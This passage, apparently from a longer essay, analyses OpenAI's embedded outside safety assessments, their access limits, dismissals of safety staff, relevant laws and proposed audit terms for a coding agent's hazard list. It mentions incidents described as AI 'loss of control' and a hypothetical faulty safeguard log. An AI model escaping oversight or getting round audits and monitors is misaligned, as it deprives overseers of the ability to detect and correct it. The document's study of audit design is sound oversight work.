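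thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the publication terms and quotes the announcements at length. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is simply unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm. The rule on employee information is a reasonable protection against gossip, and the terms are better for readers than those of the summer pilot, which didn't allow redactions to be disclosed.

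METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run, but a broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to have a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. An outsider would need that information to discover that a finding had not reached the board.

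Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but it isn't an audit.

METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an independent assessment, though it accepts free use of the company's models. OpenAI will also supply computing power and tools to Apollo and Transluce.

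### Approved staff and unread messages

Critics object most to the limits on whom the assessors can talk to and what they can read. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on the approved list.

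An approved list can hide a problem even if the company draws it up honestly. Suppose 300 people work on the coding agent and three of them know that the safeguard's log is wrong. If the company picks 20 people at random for interviews, the chance that none of the three is among them is:

$$\frac{280}{300} \times \frac{279}{299} \times \frac{278}{298} \approx 81\%$$

Assessors with access to the internal chat could find the three people in a few minutes by searching for "copy failed", provided that one of the three had mentioned it there. If the company chose the 20 people for their seniority, it could be less likely to include any of the three than if it chose at random, because the people who read logs are often junior.

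OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they have a process for getting a statement from OpenAI about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. CNA notes that AI companies also worry evaluators could take secrets to rivals.

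The worry about secrets is legitimate, but the summer pilot suggests that OpenAI could deal with it by letting assessors read the relevant chat channels on devices that never leave the building. That would still expose more than the current terms do, because chat also contains personal and commercial matters.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this scope with METR's October proposal that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The article also objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessment teams. It discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

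None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a more serious gap that thezvi points out. At the coding agent's company, four similar assessments could all go well and the release manager could still install version 2 without the promised fix.

Independence from the whole industry may be impossible for now. NPR reports that only a few dozen organisations do this work. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with some AI companies' staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. A personal tie is easier to manage than a commercial one, because an assessor with a friend on the training team can leave interviews with that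 team to a colleague.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face incident, and the ostensible reason for their dismissal was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

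One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the incident. He now says the promise of employee-like access was an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access that Altman had already promised, and says nobody had a good answer.

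Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules allowed. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now be afraid to speak openly to an assessor. A company that dismisses someone in such a case should tell its staff which conversations are safe, or the people on its approved list will say as little as they can.

### What the law requires

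NPR reported in the autumn that no law required outside evaluation of AI models, and that the EU's AI Act only recommended it. Companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice, however, must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests, unless an early search finds none or the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. A company can decline to sign the Code and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

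Illinois is an exception to NPR's statement, because its SB 315 requires outside audits by law. California's registry of auditors is meant to help companies and regulators find someone qualified. Neither measure is of much use unless auditors can also insist on adequate access. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require evaluations and to specify how extensive they should be.

Congressman Suhas Subramanyam co-sponsors the proposed FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Indian Express, the two bills would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. He also wants to require companies to report incidents, since outsiders can't ask to investigate an incident that nobody has disclosed.

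Courts may in some cases learn more than auditors, because they can order a company to hand over documents that it would never show to an auditor it had invited. But they can usually do so only after the harm has happened. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Access terms for testing a hazard list

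An outside team that wants to test the coding agent's hazard list should first write its own. The company should give the outsiders the documents, the agent and the chance to question staff, but withhold the worksheets until they have finished their list, so that the two lists are as independent as possible. The outsiders then need the full worksheets, including the hazards the company's team considered and dismissed.

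METR's proposed terms for investigating incidents are a good basis for the rest. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the coding agent's case, searching the training data could reveal that the company reset the practice computers after every task, which the company might not have thought to mention. The outsiders should choose whom to interview, and the company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering.

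The outsiders should also draw their own random sample of runs. If they find 300 failures in the sample and all are of types on the company's list, they can be 95% confident that unlisted types make up less than 1% of failures. In the trial, new types were expected to make up about 3.3% of failures, which would be about ten of the 300. The company must not choose the 300 failures, because its software will find mainly types that are already on the list.

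At the trial's failure rate of one run in 50, the sample would need about 15,000 runs. People can't read that many, so the outsiders would need AI from a different developer to read them. They would also have to check a share of its work by hand, including runs in which it found nothing. Four days wouldn't be enough, and the 20 business days in AEF-1 look more like a minimum.

The company should agree the fee before the work starts and pay it regardless of what the outsiders find. The outsiders should do no other business with the company. They should be free to publish how many hazards they added, how serious these were and what the company refused to show them. Details that would help an attacker can go to the company alone, as long as the public report states that it leaves something out. The outsiders should also return after the company has fixed the problems. For the copying safeguard,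 they could pick 29 databases themselves and watch the engineers try to restore each one.
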